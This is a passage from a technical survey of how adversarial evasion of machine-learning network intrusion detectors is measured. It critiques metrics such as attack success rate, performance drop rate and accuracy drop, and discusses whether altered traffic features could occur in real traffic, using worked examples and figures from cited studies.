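| Denial of service, nearest neighbours, more features fixed | 77.22% | 70.97% | 6.25 | 8.09% |

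In the second row, the detector missed more than 99% of the records even before the attack, so the attack gained almost nothing, yet its EIR is 100%, the highest possible. In the last row, the fall in detection is nine times as large in percentage points, but the EIR is 8%. The EIR of 100% is correct in that the attack removed every detection, but the fall in percentage points is a much better measure of harm to the network.

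The EIR is also unstable when a detector catches few attacks before perturbation. If it first catches 900 of 1,000 flows, each flow whose result changes moves the EIR by about 0.1 percentage points, but if it first catches only 7, each one moves it by 14 points. The EIR has no lower limit. The simplest detector in the automotive study looks at one packet at a time, so it can hardly ever recognise replayed packets, which are valid in themselves. It caught 0.06% of one kind of replay attack before perturbation and about 2.9% after one of the perturbations, which gives an EIR of roughly −4,700%. For another kind of replay attack, its original recall was zero, so the EIR is undefined.

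The ratio of misses after an attack to misses before it becomes enormous for an excellent detector, whose original misses were close to zero, just as the EIR becomes erratic for a very bad one. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (2020) tested a classifier for the traffic between malware and the servers that control it. The classifier missed 2.7% of malicious flows at first and 35.5% after the attacker made flows last longer. That is more than ten times as many misses, as the paper points out, but a relative fall in recall of only 34%.

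### Performance Drop Rate

Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, use the relative drop in F1 under the name Performance Drop Rate (PDR):

PDR = (F1 clean − F1 adversarial) / F1 clean × 100%

For the 10,000-flow example it is 25.8%. A negative PDR means that the score rose.

Basuki and Kurniasih trained a generator to produce records near the boundary between classes. They used its output both as extra training data for three rare types of attack and as adversarial test samples. Without the extra data, all five kinds of model had a PDR of 100% on all three types, so they recognised none of the generated samples. With it, almost every PDR was negative, and the lowest was −337.5%, for a plain neural network on infiltration attacks.

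The test set contained only seven real infiltration flows, and the results on them can be reconstructed from the published figures. The paper's main model, TabTransformer, had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.67 on this class, which corresponds to six of the seven flows detected, three false positives and an F1 of 12/16 = 0.75. If it then detected all seven generated samples and kept its three false positives, its F1 would be 14/17 = 0.824 and its PDR −9.8%, which matches the reported value, so one more detected flow would account for the whole improvement.

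The −337.5% fits the same pattern. A model that found one of the seven real flows, with two false positives, would have an F1 of 0.2. Recognising all seven generated samples would raise the F1 to 0.875 and give a PDR of −337.5%. In that case, the model with the most favourable PDR in the study missed six of seven real infiltrations. Basuki and Kurniasih also advise caution about this value, but because they suspect that the network memorised peculiarities of the generator.

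That suspicion applies to some extent to every model trained on the extra data. The generated samples are not altered versions of the clean test flows, so the PDR here compares performance on two different sets of records, one of which resembles part of the training data. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend that future work test the models against an independent generator or a standard attack. For infiltration, the generator was also trained on only 29 examples, and its output was rated bad in the paper's own quality check. Models that were not trained on this output may have failed to recognise it because it did not look much like infiltration.

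A detector with a good PDR can still raise many false alarms. After training on the generated data, the decision tree had PDRs between −3.5% and 0%. When Basuki and Kurniasih added slight random noise to benign traffic, the same tree flagged between 37% and 49% of it, depending on the amount of noise. They report this separately as a False Triggered Rate, which was between 1.5% and 2.9% for the TabTransformer model.

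### Small drops in weak detectors

A detector that catches few attacks has little accuracy to lose, so its accuracy drop can be small even though it performs poorly. This matters most when ranking many models by their drop, as a reader of Alatawi's comparison of fifteen models might do. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and naive Bayes (NB), two simple statistical classifiers, had the smallest drops in balanced accuracy, at 0.03 each, but they detected only 36% and 48% of malicious records when the test set included adversarial samples. LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, had a larger drop of 0.05 but still detected 87%.

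These recall figures understate the damage, because Alatawi added the altered records to the test set without removing the unaltered ones. About 47% of the malicious records in the second test were adversarial. The detectors' answers on the remaining records cannot have changed, so

reported recall drop = 0.47 × recall drop on altered records

Dividing by 0.47 recovers the recall on altered records alone, to within about two percentage points given the rounding in her results:

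| Model | Drop in balanced accuracy | Recall, clean | Recall, mixed test | Recall, altered records only (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.03 | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| NB | 0.03 | 54% | 48% | 41% |
| LightGBM | 0.05 | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Random forest | 0.16 | 97% | 65% | 29% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.18 | 97% | 61% | 21% |

The random forest's recall fell by 68 percentage points on altered records and by 32 points on altered and unaltered records combined. Its balanced accuracy fell by 16 points. A reader who saw only this last figure would probably think the attack was much milder.

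The small drop for NB is only partly misleading. NB caught more of the altered records than the random forest did, 41% against 29%, but it also missed 46% of ordinary attacks, and its balanced accuracy and recall together imply that it flagged about 14% of normal traffic. LDA's drop was small because it started so low. It did far worse than the random forest on clean records and no better on altered ones.

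Changing the number of malicious records also distorts F1. For one linear classifier, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) rose from 0.76 to 0.77 even though recall fell from 82% to 73%. The added records had raised the prevalence of attacks from 18% to 30%. With many more attacks to find and about the same number of false alarms, a larger share of the classifier's alerts was correct, which outweighed the loss of recall. Quadratic discriminant analysis had the largest drop in balanced accuracy of all fifteen models, but its macro-F1, only 0.46 on clean data, fell by just 0.03. Adding altered records to a test set therefore combines the effect of the attack with the effect of higher prevalence. Replacing each record with its altered version would keep the prevalence constant and isolate the effect of the attack.

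### When accuracy rises under attack

The identity for the accuracy drop assumes that benign results stay the same. Coutinho and colleagues perturbed benign records as well, so their accuracy drops combine two effects:

accuracy drop = π × (drop in recall) + (1 − π) × (drop in S)

When a model has to name the type of attack, recall here means the share of malicious records it names correctly. The second term can be negative and outweigh the first. On CICIDS, when models had to name the type of attack, one of the two model families averaged 77.3% accuracy after perturbation, 17.76 points higher than before, even though 87.6% of malicious records passed as normal and the MCC was 0.07.

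The traffic mix is a likely explanation. Basuki and Kurniasih put the benign share of this dataset at roughly 80%. If Coutinho and colleagues used about the same mix, a clean accuracy of 59.5% means that the models classified at most 74% of normal records correctly and raised false alarms on at least 26%. After perturbation, they would have classified at least 93% of normal records correctly, since they could have classified at most 12.4% of attacks correctly. The perturbation would then have pushed records of all kinds towards the "normal" label, which corrects many false alarms but hides most attacks. The first effect counts about four times as much towards accuracy because there are about four normal records for every attack.

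Even without such a reversal, the accuracy drop and the ASR can rank detectors differently. Coutinho and colleagues averaged over datasets and settings and compared their standard models with a more compact family that stores patterns in Bloom filters, a space-saving kind of memory:

| Perturbation | Accuracy drop, standard | Accuracy drop, compact | ASR, standard | ASR, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
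| FGSM | 35.9 points | 24.6 points | 47.9% | 51.7% |
| Random, straight-line budget | 27.0 points | 15.7 points | 32.5% | 36.8% |
| Random, budget per feature | 24.5 points | 13.5 points | 31.5% | 35.6% |

Under all three perturbations, the compact models look more robust by accuracy drop but less robust by attack success rate. Coutinho and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in clean accuracy, to prevalence and to the pooling of very different configurations. They conclude that a smaller accuracy drop does not imply less evasion.

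On Bot-IoT, where nearly every record is an attack, the standard models kept an average accuracy of 93.4% in separating attacks from normal traffic, but their MCC was only 0.10. With so few normal records, a detector can have a low MCC without raising any false alarms. Suppose a test set has 10 normal records and 9,990 attacks, and a detector recognises all the normal records but misses 6.6% of the attacks. Its accuracy is 93.4% and its MCC is 0.12. The MCC is low because 659 of the 669 records the detector calls normal are attacks, which the accuracy does not show. A reader needs the miss rate and the false alarm rate to tell which kind of error caused a low MCC.

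### Drops or recall alone

Despite these problems, drop measures are useful because they subtract the failures that existed before the attack. For Hossain and Moriano's decision tree on the "reverse light off" recording, for example, the unconditional ASR under FGSM was 43.8%, but recall fell by only half a percentage point, which is a much fairer measure of the attack's effect. A network's owner can also use the drop to see how much of the normal service an attack would take away.

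Accuracy and F1 can also reflect harm that an ASR for missed attacks leaves out. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* argues for reporting precision, recall and F1 under attack because false alarms and missed attacks can both have severe consequences. The results of Coutinho and colleagues on UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, support this. After perturbation, their standard models let 31% of attacks pass as normal, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 46%. Since the models still flagged 69% of the attacks, they must have correctly classified fewer than 46% of the normal records. More than half of normal traffic therefore triggered false alarms, which the ASR of 31% does not include.

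*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* takes the opposite position for its own experiments. Its attacker does not alter benign traffic, so the study treats true negatives and false positives as constant and mainly reports recall under attack and the change from the clean test. This is sound if the assumption holds, because every drop in the first table of this section then follows from the fall in recall and from quantities that the attack does not change. An accuracy drop would only add the arbitrary influence of prevalence.

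Recall alone is less suitable for choosing a detector. A constant false alarm rate cancels out when one detector is compared before and after perturbation, but two detectors can have different rates. On one kind of replay attack in the automotive study, a small recurrent network had 69% recall and 27% precision without perturbations, while CANdito, a more complex detector, had 42% recall and 65% precision. The recurrent network still had the higher recall under most of the perturbations, but about three in four of its alerts on unperturbed traffic were false.

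The assumption can also fail when a detector judges traffic in context. All but one of the automotive detectors look at windows of 40 packets, which may contain both malicious and legitimate ones. A legitimate packet that follows an altered one can therefore get a different score even though it is unchanged. The study notes that a successful evasion enters the window and affects later classifications, but it does not apply this to false positives. Network flows can have the same problem. Some features in NSL-KDD count connections to the same destination in the previous two seconds, so an attacker who spaced out malicious connections would also change the features of benign ones nearby.

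Researchers can check for such effects by counting false alarms again during the attack. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy alongside the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. With the prevalence, these two figures are enough to calculate the share of benign flows that raise no alert:

S = (accuracy − π·R) / (1 − π)

In the 10,000-flow example under attack, this is (0.946 − 0.1 × 0.55) / 0.9 = 0.99, the same as before the attack, so the whole accuracy drop came from missed attacks.

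## Whether a successful evasion is still a working attack

An attack success rate measures how often an attack makes the detector give a wrong answer. For a real intrusion, actual traffic must also be able to produce the altered features and still do its malicious work. Many studies report only the detector's errors.

*SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on intrusion detectors that could occur in real networks, gives an example in which the three conditions come apart. Slowloris is a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. It sends a packet on each connection every 20 to 30 seconds, because the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. An attacker might try to disguise such a flow by changing its shortest and longest gaps between packets:

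| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Could traffic have these gaps? | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | Yes | No, the server closes the connection first |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No | No |

If all three versions fool the detector, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100%. But only two of them could occur in a network and only one would harm the server, so the rate is 33% if only working attacks count as successes.

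### Features that no traffic could have

Attacks on features easily produce impossible flows, because software computes many of the features from the same packets. Suppose a flow's packets are 500 to 520 bytes long, with a mean of 510, and the researcher has rescaled packet lengths from 0–1,500 bytes to 0–1. A budget of ε = 0.05 per feature then allows a change of 75 bytes. If the gradient points toward a higher mean and a lower maximum, the attack sets the mean to 585 bytes and the maximum to 445. No set of packets can have a mean length above its maximum, but the classifier returns a score for any list of numbers.

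In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) counted how often this kind of contradiction occurs. Their detector was a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained on UNSW-NB15. It used 24 timing features and 25 volume features, such as byte totals and packet lengths. Before any adversarial changes, it caught 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service records, and they calculated the ASR only on those 4,788. They then ran FGSM and PGD on the timing features, the volume features or both.

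They converted the altered features back to their original units and applied eight checks. Three compare pairs of features that record the same byte total, for the whole flow and for each direction. Another requires the variance of packet length to equal the square of its standard deviation. Three more require the mean packet length to lie between the minimum and the maximum. The last requires every feature of the return traffic to stay at zero in flows where the victim sent nothing back. All the original records passed.

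At the largest budget, ε = 0.1, many of the successful evasions failed at least one check. The last two columns here leave those out:

| Features altered | Attack | Successes | ASR | Successes without a violation | ASR without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 | 81.35% | 1 | 0.02% |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 | 80.85% | 6 | 0.13% |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 | 72.41% | 45 | 0.94% |
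| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 | 61.45% | 2,884 | 60.23% |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 | 60.78% | 43 | 0.90% |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 | 59.98% | 1,254 | 26.19% |

Volume-only PGD falls from the most successful attack to the least, while timing-only FGSM loses only about a percentage point and rises from fourth to first.

These rates keep all 4,788 attempts in the denominator. A researcher could instead exclude the invalid attempts, as Hossain and Moriano do when they discard messages that break the protocol's rules. Volume-only FGSM would then have 45 successes among 221 altered records without a violation, or 20.4% instead of 0.94%. Those 221 records are a small and possibly unusual group, so 0.94% better reflects what the attack achieved.

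The timing-only results probably look better than they should, because none of the eight checks compares one timing feature with another. If a flow has packets in both directions, a timing-only attack cannot fail any of them, even if it makes the mean gap between packets longer than the longest gap. All the timing violations came from flows in which the victim had sent nothing back. The new ranking therefore depends partly on which contradictions the researchers looked for.

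Espindola and colleagues also compared the correlations between features before and after each attack. Timing-only FGSM changed them by 0.20 on average and reversed the sign of 66 of the 219 strong ones, while volume-only PGD changed them by 0.06 and reversed none. When they altered the timing of actual packets and recomputed the features, the average change was only 0.016 at the largest setting, with no reversals. The size of those packet changes can't be compared with ε, but the contrast suggests that many of the 2,884 remaining flows could not exist either.

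The study covers one neural network and one class of traffic. Espindola and colleagues point out that a flow that passes every check has none of the contradictions on their list, but it may still be traffic that no one could produce.

### Discarding invalid flows or avoiding them

The 0.02% also does not show that the detector is safe from changes in volume, because the attacks were not designed to pass the checks. For example, if the standard deviation of packet length rises from 100 bytes to 110, the variance must rise from 10,000 to 12,100. An attack that changes the two independently will almost always break this rule, but one that recalculates the variance never will, and it might evade the detector just as often.

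*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on a corrected release of the public dataset CIC-IDS2017. Every original flow satisfied eight identities, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. On average, each identity failed in 74% to 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack and budget. Zaro then repeated the main attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step.

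The recalculation hardly weakened the attacks. The most damaging one queried the detector for scores and had a budget that let a typical feature grow or shrink about fivefold. Against it, a convolutional neural network's detection rate was 18.7% without the recalculation and 20.7% with it. For a transformer, another type of neural network, the rates were 66.7% and 65.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. If Zaro had discarded the inconsistent flows instead, most of the successes would probably have disappeared, and the detectors would have looked much more robust than they were.

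Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, also built the constraints into the attack. Their method changes only features that an attacker could influence and moves each result back into the permitted range. It still evaded a deep-learning detector. Filtering is a reasonable way to audit a published ASR, but a test of the detector should use an attack designed to satisfy the constraints.

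Silva's master's dissertation, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), proposes penalising invalid samples instead of removing them. Silva's evaluation tool, AURORA, lowers an attack's success rate if the altered samples are invalid or far from the originals. In a case study, the success rate also fell when Silva adjusted the altered data to make it valid. This seems to conflict with Zaro's result, but the two studies used different models and attacks, and adjusting a sample after the attack has altered it may undo the change that fooled the model.

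A penalised rate is hard to interpret because it no longer gives the proportion of attempts that had a particular outcome. If an invalid success counted for half, 400 valid successes in 1,000 attempts would score 40%, and so would 800 invalid ones, which nobody could carry out. The penalty for distance is also questionable for network traffic, since an intruder only needs traffic that evades the detector and still carries out the attack.

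### Evasions that are no longer attacks

Every ASR is calculated on the assumption that altered malicious traffic is still malicious. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*. They applied two popular feature-space attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and suggest that the detector's errors may occur because the attacks distort the traffic classes, not because the detector has real weaknesses. For example, a flood attack needs a high packet rate. If altering the features lowers that rate to the level of ordinary browsing, "benign" is arguably the correct label, but the ASR still counts the result as a successful attack.

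Catillo and colleagues suggest that an attack altered to evade detection may no longer work. They present this as an intuition and their results as an initial warning, but the logic is sound. Consistency checks do not solve the problem, because a harmless flow can pass them. A researcher has to state what the attack must achieve and test whether the altered version still achieves it. For a flood, this could be a minimum packet rate, and for password guessing, a minimum number of guesses per hour. Whether an attack works is partly a matter of degree, so the choice of minimum will affect the attack success rate.

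Pierazzi and colleagues require a problem-space attack to preserve function. As *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises their requirements, the attacker must also be able to make the change, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible.

### Editing recorded packets

If a researcher edits packets and then recomputes the features, the features are automatically consistent. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026) did this for Modbus TCP, a protocol used to control industrial equipment. They delayed the attacker's packets, padded them with null bytes, or did both. Their rules kept the packets in order, the headers consistent and every message within the protocol's 260-byte limit.

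The study tested three tree-based classifiers against five versions of the attack from three positions: a device outside the industrial network, an operator's console inside it, and a field device. The detection rate fell below 50% in 31 of the 45 cases. Before the attack, it was almost 100% for the outside device but only 78% to 84% for the console, so a smaller drop was enough to bring the console below 50%. Measuring the drop relative to the starting rate barely changes the result, as detection fell by at least half in 30 of the 45 cases.

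The effect of delaying packets depended heavily on the attacker's position. Detection stayed above 99% when the delays came from outside the network, but fell to 2% or less when a compromised field device delayed packets as far as the rules allowed. Combining delays with padding sometimes worked worse than using one method alone. For the console, the random forest originally caught 83.0% of flows. It caught 21.6% after the longest delays, 78.6% after padding every packet and 82.3% after both. Galli and colleagues suggest that larger payloads and longer transmission times may together resemble the normal variation in legitimate traffic.

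Galli and colleagues edited recorded traffic and did not send the altered packets to real equipment. They rely on their rules to preserve the attack's function, but a real device might still reject the extra bytes. Their strongest delay moves each malicious packet to just before the next packet in the recording. If that next packet is the victim's reply, the victim appears to answer almost instantly. An attacker cannot arrange this on a live network, because delaying a request would also delay the reply.

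### Changing the command

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, argue that edited traffic recordings give the attacker too much control, because an ordinary intruder cannot reach the router that captures the packets. They propose running a different command on a machine the attacker already controls and capturing the new traffic. They searched 316 papers and found at most one earlier study that tested this.

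Their main example is a tool that guesses passwords for remote logins. One option determines whether it makes several guesses over each connection, usually six, or opens a new connection for every guess. Switching between the two changes a single character of the command. Verkerken and colleagues recorded both variants in a home network with more than 35 active devices, then trained five detectors on each variant and tested them on the other:

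| Detector | Trained on several guesses, tested on one | Trained on one guess, tested on several |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% detected | 0% detected |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 49% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | 100% |

Every detector had caught at least 99.9% of the variant it was trained on. These evasions meet all three conditions, since the tool actually ran and the features came from its traffic. Most of the rates are 0% or 100%, probably because one command produces many nearly identical flows. These flows are not independent attempts, so many of them may provide little more evidence than a few.

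Verkerken and colleagues also used two public datasets, but they had to create the new variant for these in a simulated network, which makes the cause of a missed detection less certain. A random forest trained on one of the datasets caught none of the new variant, but it also caught none of the original variant when the simulated network had different delays and error rates. The home network avoids this problem because both variants came from that network.

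They then tried to imitate the change by editing features. Since the tool makes about six guesses per connection, they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated all dependent features, so the result broke no rule. Three of the five detectors trained on the real variant caught none of the imitation, although they caught nearly all the real traffic. A researcher relying on the edited features would have reported complete evasion for those three. The factor of six was wrong because each connection also needs setup packets, however many guesses follow. In the home network, the tool sent only about 60% more packets per flow when it made several guesses.

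This is good evidence that features can pass every consistency check and still misrepresent an attack. It is debatable whether changing the command counts as an adversarial attack, because it involves no search for the detector's weak points, and the failure could equally be explained by too few variants in the training data. An intruder would benefit either way. But the 0% detection rate applies to one pair of commands, and an average over many commands would depend on which ones the researcher chose. Adding the new variant to the training data raised its detection above 99.9%, but other variants could still get through.

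### The case for feature-space tests

Feature-space tests let researchers apply the same change to many models and repeat the test on any public dataset, without access to a network. They also show how sensitive a classifier is to small changes in known attacks, which is why Zaro recommends continuing to report their results. Some studies state the limits of their results clearly. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, describe their evasions as a vulnerability of the model, not as proof that someone could send such traffic. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that its unconstrained changes may produce records that no real flow could have.

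Feature-space attacks are also realistic if the attacker can reach the system that computes or transmits the features, such as a router that exports flow records. Espindola and colleagues treat this as a separate point of attack. However, Apruzzese and colleagues note that security planning normally rules out an attacker with access to the NIDS, since someone with that access can bypass any defence. An intruder who controlled the flow records could also delete them, although missing records might attract attention.

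Researchers agree less on whether feature-space tests exaggerate the danger. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* argues that their success rates systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. This is true if the attack searches perfectly within a fixed limit on feature changes, because only some of the feature lists it can try correspond to real flows. But real attackers have no such limit. Changing one option of the password tool made connections last about five times as long, a far larger change than most feature-space tests allow. A feature-space ASR can therefore be too high or too low.

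Each kind of test supports a different claim:

| Test | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the features freely | The classifier gives a wrong answer close to a known attack | Whether any traffic has those features |
| Edit the features under consistency rules | The error does not depend on the contradictions that the rules cover | Whether an attacker can produce the traffic and whether it works |
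| Edit recorded packets and recompute the features | Changes to packets can lead to evasion | Whether the network and the victim would react as in the recording |
| Run a changed attack and capture its traffic | An attack that someone can carry out evades this detector, and works if the researcher confirms its effect | Results for other commands, networks and detectors |

Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, doubt that training a detector on feature-space examples protects it against altered packets. A detector that resists small changes may also still miss new kinds of attack. Zaro's transformer caught 94.6% of flows under the strongest attack with a moderate budget, but on average it caught only 22.8% of an attack family that was left out of its training data.

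A feature-space test can support a stronger claim when it is exhaustive and finds no evasion. Zaro used an exact solver to search for any permitted change that would hide a flow from two tree-based detectors. At the moderate budget, it proved that no such change existed for at least 99.8% of the flows tested. This guarantee covers every real flow within the same limits, so it holds without checking which feature lists are realistic. It would not cover the password tool, because the tool's option changes how many replies the server sends. Zaro's attacker can change only 42 of the 82 features and cannot change the server's replies.

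## How attacker effort changes the result

An intruder might evade a detector by slightly delaying one packet or only after a month of probing, and either counts as one success in the attack success rate (ASR). A rate of 40% is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states how far the attacker could change each flow, how many queries and how much time the search took, and what the attacker knew about the detector.

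### Distance measures and scaling

Researchers usually describe effort with the perturbation budget ε, but similar values of ε can allow very different attacks. For a change δ to n features,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

Espindola and colleagues let their attacks change each of 49 features by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that uses all of this moves the flow a straight-line distance of √49 × 0.1 = 0.7. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, limited the straight-line distance itself, to at most 0.15 over 76 features. If an attacker spread that evenly, each feature would move by only 0.15/√76 = 0.017. The budget of 0.15 looks larger than the budget of 0.1, but the distance it allows is almost five times shorter. (It is more generous in one respect, since the attacker may spend all of it on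 a single feature.)

Feature scaling matters just as much. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The study describes ε = 0.01 as 1% of the normalised range, but after this scaling it is 1% of a standard deviation. In the first section's example, a budget of 0.05 allowed a 30-second change in flow duration. Under this scaling, the same budget would allow only a 2-second change if the durations had a standard deviation of 40 seconds.

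The choice of distance measure can determine which detector looks robust. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) presents a platform for testing security classifiers with 15 attacks and 12 detectors. It limits some attacks to a change of 0.05 per feature. For others, which tend to alter only a few features, it limits the sum of all changes to 1. Against logistic regression on network traffic, the FGSM attack succeeded 6.2% of the time under the per-feature limit, and the JSMA attack 98.4% under the limit on the sum.

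Both figures can be right. Logistic regression scores a flow by summing its features, each multiplied by a weight wⱼ. Under the per-feature limit, an attacker can lower that score by at most 0.05 × Σ|wⱼ|, which FGSM achieves if it can alter every feature. Under the limit on total change, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by max|wⱼ|. If the 80 features had equal weights, the per-feature limit would allow four times the reduction that the limit on total change allows. If one feature had nearly all the weight, the limit on total change would allow about twenty times the reduction that the per-feature limit allows. Zhang, Liu and Dong call logistic regression the most robust of their models, but this is true only for some of the attacks they tried.

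### Success at a fixed budget or the smallest change needed

There are two common ways to report effort. A researcher can fix ε and count the flows that evade detection, or can search for the smallest change that hides each flow and report, say, the median. If dᵢ is the smallest change that hides flow i, the two are related by

ASR(ε) = (number of flows with dᵢ ≤ ε) / (number of flows attacked)

The attack success rate can be plotted against the attacker's budget, ε. Many papers instead plot robust accuracy, which falls as the budget grows.

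A curve is useful because the ranking of two detectors can depend on ε. Suppose detectors A and B both catch the same 900 malicious flows from the 10,000-flow example, and an attacker finds the smallest change that hides each one:

| Smallest change needed | Flows, detector A | Flows, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | 45 | 270 |
| Over 0.01, up to 0.05 | 495 | 90 |
| Over 0.05, up to 0.1 | 270 | 135 |
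| Over 0.1 | 90 | 405 |

Adding up the rows gives the ASR at each budget:

| Budget ε | ASR, detector A | ASR, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% |

A paper would recommend A if it tested only ε = 0.01, and B if it tested only ε = 0.1. The median smallest change also favours B, but it doesn't reflect the 270 flows that get past B with almost no change. If intruders can only make small changes without breaking their attack, A is the better choice.

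The categorical study contains a real example. It used ACI-IoT-2023, a collection of about 1.2 million flows from connected devices, with benign traffic and eleven types of attack. It compared a random forest with two neural networks. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design for sequences. The study calls the other a convolutional network (CNN), although all its layers are fully connected. The attacks were FGSM and a 40-step version of PGD, and the results below are accuracy over all classes:

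| Attack | ε | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The CNN performs much better than the LSTM at ε = 0.01, but the LSTM performs slightly better at both larger values of ε, under both attacks. The study recommends the CNN for real deployments, which is reasonable if intruders make only small changes. Otherwise, the two models are nearly equal.

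All three budgets were too large to be informative for the random forest, because its accuracy had already collapsed at the smallest. Even ε = 0.01 may be a big change for some features. The model's inputs include the time of each flow, so the forest may have learned when each attack took place. If the traffic was spread evenly over five days, ε = 0.01, or 1% of a standard deviation, would allow a shift of about 21 minutes.

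Attacks can also look equally strong at one budget and differ at others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of finding a single change that hides many flows at once. At a budget of 0.04, every method made the detector miss about 20% of malicious flows. At 0.09, the new attack and an older one both reached 72%, but the new one hid more flows at larger budgets.

### When a larger budget gives fewer successes

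An attacker with a budget of 0.1 may make any change that a budget of 0.05 allows. If the attack always found a successful change when one existed, the ASR would never fall as ε grew. But Espindola and colleagues found that FGSM on timing and volume features together succeeded less often beyond ε = 0.05. The detector was the same at every budget, so the decline comes from a weak search and is not evidence of robustness.

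The attack settings may explain this. This version of FGSM picks one direction for each flow and tries 30 evenly spaced distances along it, up to ε, so doubling ε doubles the gaps between distances. Suppose a flow evades detection only at distances between 0.021 and 0.022. With ε = 0.05, the search tries 0.0217 and succeeds. With ε = 0.1, it tries 0.0200 and then 0.0233, missing that range.

The same logic applies to the choice of features. An attacker who may alter both groups can also leave one alone, so the best possible attack on both groups must succeed at least as often as any attack on one. In the earlier results for ε = 0.1, however, FGSM succeeded less often on both groups (60.8%) than PGD did on volume features alone (81.4%). The FGSM result therefore understates the success rate an attacker could achieve on both groups by more than 20 percentage points.

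A researcher can prevent such declines by keeping every successful change found at a smaller budget and counting it at the larger ones too. This is less realistic for a transfer attack, because the attacker can't check which version fools the real detector. In the categorical study, the attacks on the random forest were transfer attacks, using changes computed on the CNN. Under PGD, the forest's accuracy rose slightly between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. An attacker without feedback could well have used the larger, less effective changes, though a defender shouldn't count on that.

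### Comparing the attacks themselves

A weak attack makes any detector look robust, so the attack needs testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes three problems with how researchers test attacks. They test them on different models and with different measures. They use library versions that nobody has checked against the original code. They also let some attacks use much more computation than others, for example by restarting several times.

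The AttackBench benchmark runs every attack on the same models with the same limit on computation. It counts each model query and each gradient computation. It also keeps the best change found during the search, whereas many libraries return the last one. The result for each attack is a curve of robust accuracy against ε.

The area under this curve depends on the model's initial accuracy as well as on the attack, so AttackBench compares each attack with a best-known curve, which joins the lowest accuracies that any tested attack achieved at each ε. An attack's local optimality score depends on the area between its own curve and the best-known one, and is scaled so that 1 means the two curves coincide. Global optimality is the average of this score over all models.

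Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. Their most striking result was for APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On a standard set of small images, its optimality was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the function that the attack tries to maximise. Espindola and colleagues also used ART, but they ran different attacks, so this result does not mean that their code was faulty. It is still a good reason to report the library and its version, as they did.

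Optimality compares an attack with the best-known curve, which is built only from the attacks in the benchmark, so an attack could score 1 and still be far from the true worst case. The ranking may also differ for network traffic, where many features depend on each other.

Results on security data can vary as much between attacks. In CARE's tests of a support vector machine on network traffic, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 1.6% of the time and FGSM 97.9%, both under the limit of 0.05 per feature. Almost every flow could be changed to fool the detector, but the Carlini-Wagner attack usually failed to find those changes, so a study that used only that attack would have found the detector very robust.

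### Queries and time

For an attacker who learns by sending traffic to the detector, the number of queries may matter more than the size of the change, because each failure risks an alert. It is easy to understate this cost by averaging only over successes. Suppose an attack on the 900 flows may use up to 1,000 queries per flow. It hides 360 flows after 200 queries each on average, and uses up all 1,000 on each of the other 540. The total is

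360 × 200 + 540 × 1,000 = 612,000 queries

Counting failed searches, the attack used 1,700 queries per successful evasion, although the average successful search took 200. A curve of success rate against number of queries would be even more useful, because a network owner who blocks a sender after 20 alerts only needs to know the success rate at low query counts.

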